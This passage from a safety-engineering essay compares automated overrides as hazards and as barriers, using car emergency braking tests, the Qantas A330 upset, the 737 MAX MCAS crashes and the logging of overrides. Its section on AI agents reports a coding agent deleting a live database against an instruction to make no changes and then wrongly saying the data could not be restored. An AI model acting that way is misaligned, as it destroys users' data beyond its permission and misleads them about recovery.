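The two estimates of harm differ by a factor of 100. Under-reporting explains part of the gap, but the increase in struck cars also includes some that needed to brake. For example, a car may correctly stop just short of a stationary truck and then be hit by the van behind. Complaints about braking for no reason would omit this case. An analyst should model it as a partial success with its own consequence, because braking prevented one crash but led to another.

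The 160 may also be too high because it applies the result from a few car models to the whole country. If every car had emergency braking, the van behind would also be more likely to stop in time. The 1.6 may be too low because it includes only crashes that someone reported and linked to the brake.

On either estimate, the system prevents more crashes than it causes. The Honda crashes would have to be undercounted by a factor of 250 to cancel the benefit. But the risk ratio depends heavily on a harm figure that nobody has measured directly and that many evaluations omit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary, *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, excludes crashes in which the equipped car was only struck from behind, because the system wouldn't be expected to prevent them. That makes sense for measuring the benefit, but it removes the crashes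 that unneeded braking is most likely to cause.

The missing denominator is the number of times the system braked unnecessarily, ideally per million miles. With that figure, an analyst could separate how often the system brakes unnecessarily from how often such braking ends in a crash. The break-even calculation for the vessel needs both quantities. Cars that transmit data to their makers might provide the first, and PARTS recommends using such data to find out when the systems were on and when they acted.

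### How the US standard tests for both failures

A US standard will require emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. That deadline stands unless regulators act, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) covers both failure to brake and unneeded braking. The car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from any test speed between 10 and 80 km/h without help from the driver. In some tests, at 70 to 100 km/h, the driver also brakes. Other tests use slower vehicles, braking vehicles and dummies of adult and child pedestrians.

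To test for unneeded braking, the car is driven over a steel plate like those that cover holes in roadworks. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, which makes test equipment, lists another test in which the car passes between two vehicles. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. A car that braked for the plate at 0.2 g would pass, although it would slow by about 7 km/h every second.

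These tests can catch particular mistakes, but passing them does not establish how often a system fails in ordinary traffic. A fault tree for emergency braking, like the one built by Yuhas and Easwaran, needs those probabilities for both missed and unneeded braking. The general test conditions exclude rain, fog, bridges and overhead signs, any of which might cause detection errors. Learned systems can also intervene unnecessarily in situations that resemble neither the plate nor the two vehicles.

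The standard will make operating records more useful in one respect, because a car with the equipment will usually have it on. With a few exceptions, such as police vehicles and towing, manufacturers may not let drivers switch the system off, and it must return to its normal setting each time the car starts. However, the standard will also eliminate new cars without the system, so analysts will lose their comparison group. PARTS already had so few unequipped cars from 2020 onwards that it had to estimate the effect of model year from older ones.

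### The A330 upset near Learmonth

Accident investigations show the order of events and why the function acted, which crash statistics do not. They are most useful for finding sequences that the safety analysis omitted or misjudged. Both functions in the following cases followed rules that engineers had written, rather than learned ones.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly pitched down, then did so again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

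The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report AO-2008-070 traced the aircraft's movement to a faulty unit, one of three that supplied flight data, which was sending short bursts of false readings. The data included the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle is too high.

The flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings. If one jumped, they ignored the new value and used a stored one for 1.2 seconds. But if a second false spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as genuine. They then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and two functions meant to prevent excessive nose-up attitudes together commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator.

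These functions are barriers in an event tree for a stall, but on this flight there was no stall to prevent, so their action was the initiating event.

The ATSB found that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered the effects of frequent data spikes. Because the assessment had not identified this sequence, it is unlikely to have assigned it a severity class or estimated the pilots' probability of recovering from it. The upset's outcome fits the certification category "hazardous", which covers serious injury to a small number of occupants and has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

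The 2008 upset of Qantas Flight 72, in which the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down in response to false angle-of-attack data, was the only known event of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That is a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is below the certification limit of 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures. But one event is weak evidence, and the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit.

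The crew quickly regained control, but by then many passengers had already hit the ceiling, especially those without a fastened seat belt. The credit the crew deserves depends on the end state, because they may have prevented a crash but could not have prevented most of the injuries.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 went into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

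Boeing had fitted the aircraft with MCAS, a function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. MCAS compensated for a change in how the aircraft handled near a stall. It used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots countered it with the trim switches, it activated again after five seconds.

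Boeing's safety assessment classed an unneeded MCAS activation in the normal range of flight as "major", a category below both "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In more extreme manoeuvres, it classed the same failure as hazardous. The lower classification relied on pilots, who Boeing assumed would recognise the resulting movement, counter it with the controls and trim, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued, according to the NTSB's 2019 review.

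The credit for pilot recovery was therefore hidden in the severity class. US certification guidance allows a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one up to about once in a billion. If an activation ends in a crash unless pilots respond promptly, classifying it as major because they will respond amounts to crediting them with reducing the risk by a factor of up to 10,000. Layer of protection analysis usually credits an operator's response to an alarm with a factor of 10.

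The evidence for giving the pilots' response so much credit was poor. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee reported that Boeing relied on pilots responding within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. The NTSB also found that Boeing's simulator tests simulated the unneeded tail movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the false reading also triggered the control column's stall warning and caused disagreements between the two pilots' instruments, which made the original fault harder for the pilots to diagnose.

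Better pilot performance would not have solved every problem. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They later restored electric power, and MCAS activated again.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event, and has limited authority so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Each change addresses a separate number in the vessel calculation: how often the unneeded override occurs, how many times it repeats, and how likely it is to cause harm.

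### AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most public records of AI agents, like the aviation cases, describe what went wrong but give no count of ordinary operation. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, while under his instruction to make no changes. He said it also told him the data could not be restored, but he then restored it. The agent started the sequence and gave bad advice about recovery, and a person had to stop the harm. This case shows that such failures can happen, but it doesn't give a probability for the agent's role as either hazard source or safety barrier.

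The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, gathers reports of harm and near-harm, but no public register seems to count the harm that agents have prevented. Companies announce individual successes. For example, Google said in July 2025 that Big Sleep, its agent for finding security flaws, had helped stop attackers from exploiting a flaw in the SQLite database software. But outsiders can't tell from such an announcement how often the agent looked and found nothing, how often it raised a false alarm, or whether the attack would have succeeded.

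Tests can at least provide a denominator for hazards, as the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 report of 122 runs does. But an analyst assessing a component as both a hazard source and a safety barrier needs to know not only how many runs were harmful, but also how many harmful sequences would have continued if the agent had not stepped in.

A company's count of blocked actions does not fill this gap either, because some of those actions would have been harmless and another safeguard might have stopped some of the rest. An analyst who counted every blocked action as a prevented accident would overstate the safeguard's value, as with the vessel's override log.

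### Why saves go unrecorded

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same false sensor reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crew, with another pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the maintenance log omitted both the continuous stall warning and the use of the trim switches. The engineers in Jakarta and the next crew lacked the information that might have prevented the accident.

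Crews recovered on one of the three flights on which MCAS is known to have acted on a false reading. This gives an estimated probability of two in three that a crew fails to recover, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99%. The count could also omit some recoveries, because crashes are investigated thoroughly, while a problem on a flight that lands safely may hardly be mentioned.

This bias can be large. Suppose the vessel's plant records every overpressure that the override misses but only one in twenty of those it stops. Over a century, the file would contain 5 misses and, on average, half a save, so the override would appear to fail on 91% of demands instead of 33%. Counting every harmless override as a save would lower the estimate to 9%, so the estimate depends heavily on what the plant records as a save.

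Collecting more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The plant has to log every override when it happens, before anyone knows the outcome.

| What to log | What it allows the analyst to do |
|---|---|
| Each override, and the command it replaced | Count interventions that left no incident |
| Readings and plant state just before it | Decide whether there was a demand |
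| What started the sequence | Separate self-caused sequences from others |
| Software version and state of the other barriers | Discard outdated figures and spot shared failures |
| Judged or simulated outcome without the override | Separate saves from unneeded overrides |
| Operating hours and a sample of periods without an override | Find missed demands and calculate rates |

The outcome without the override is the hardest entry to obtain. For a pressure vessel, engineers could run a simulation from the logged state with the override disabled, as aviation analysts do with collision avoidance. AI agents that work in software can be easier to test this way, because a developer can copy the files and tools into an isolated environment and let the blocked action proceed. This method works less well if the consequences depend on people or other systems outside the copy.

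Where simulation isn't possible, reviewers have to judge what would have happened without the override, and even small errors matter because unneeded overrides outnumber saves. A thousand vessels like the example would produce about 100 saves and 490 harmless unneeded overrides a year. If reviewers classified 95% of each group correctly, they would count about 120 saves, of which about 25 would really be unneeded overrides. With the 50 misses, the override would appear to fail on 29% of demands, which is much closer to the true 33% than the figure from either biased record.

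The reviewers should not rely on the component's explanation of why it acted. If a misreading caused the override, the same misreading will make the override look necessary in the log. Readings from a separate gauge, or a simulation that doesn't use the controller's estimate of the plant's state, could reveal the mistake.
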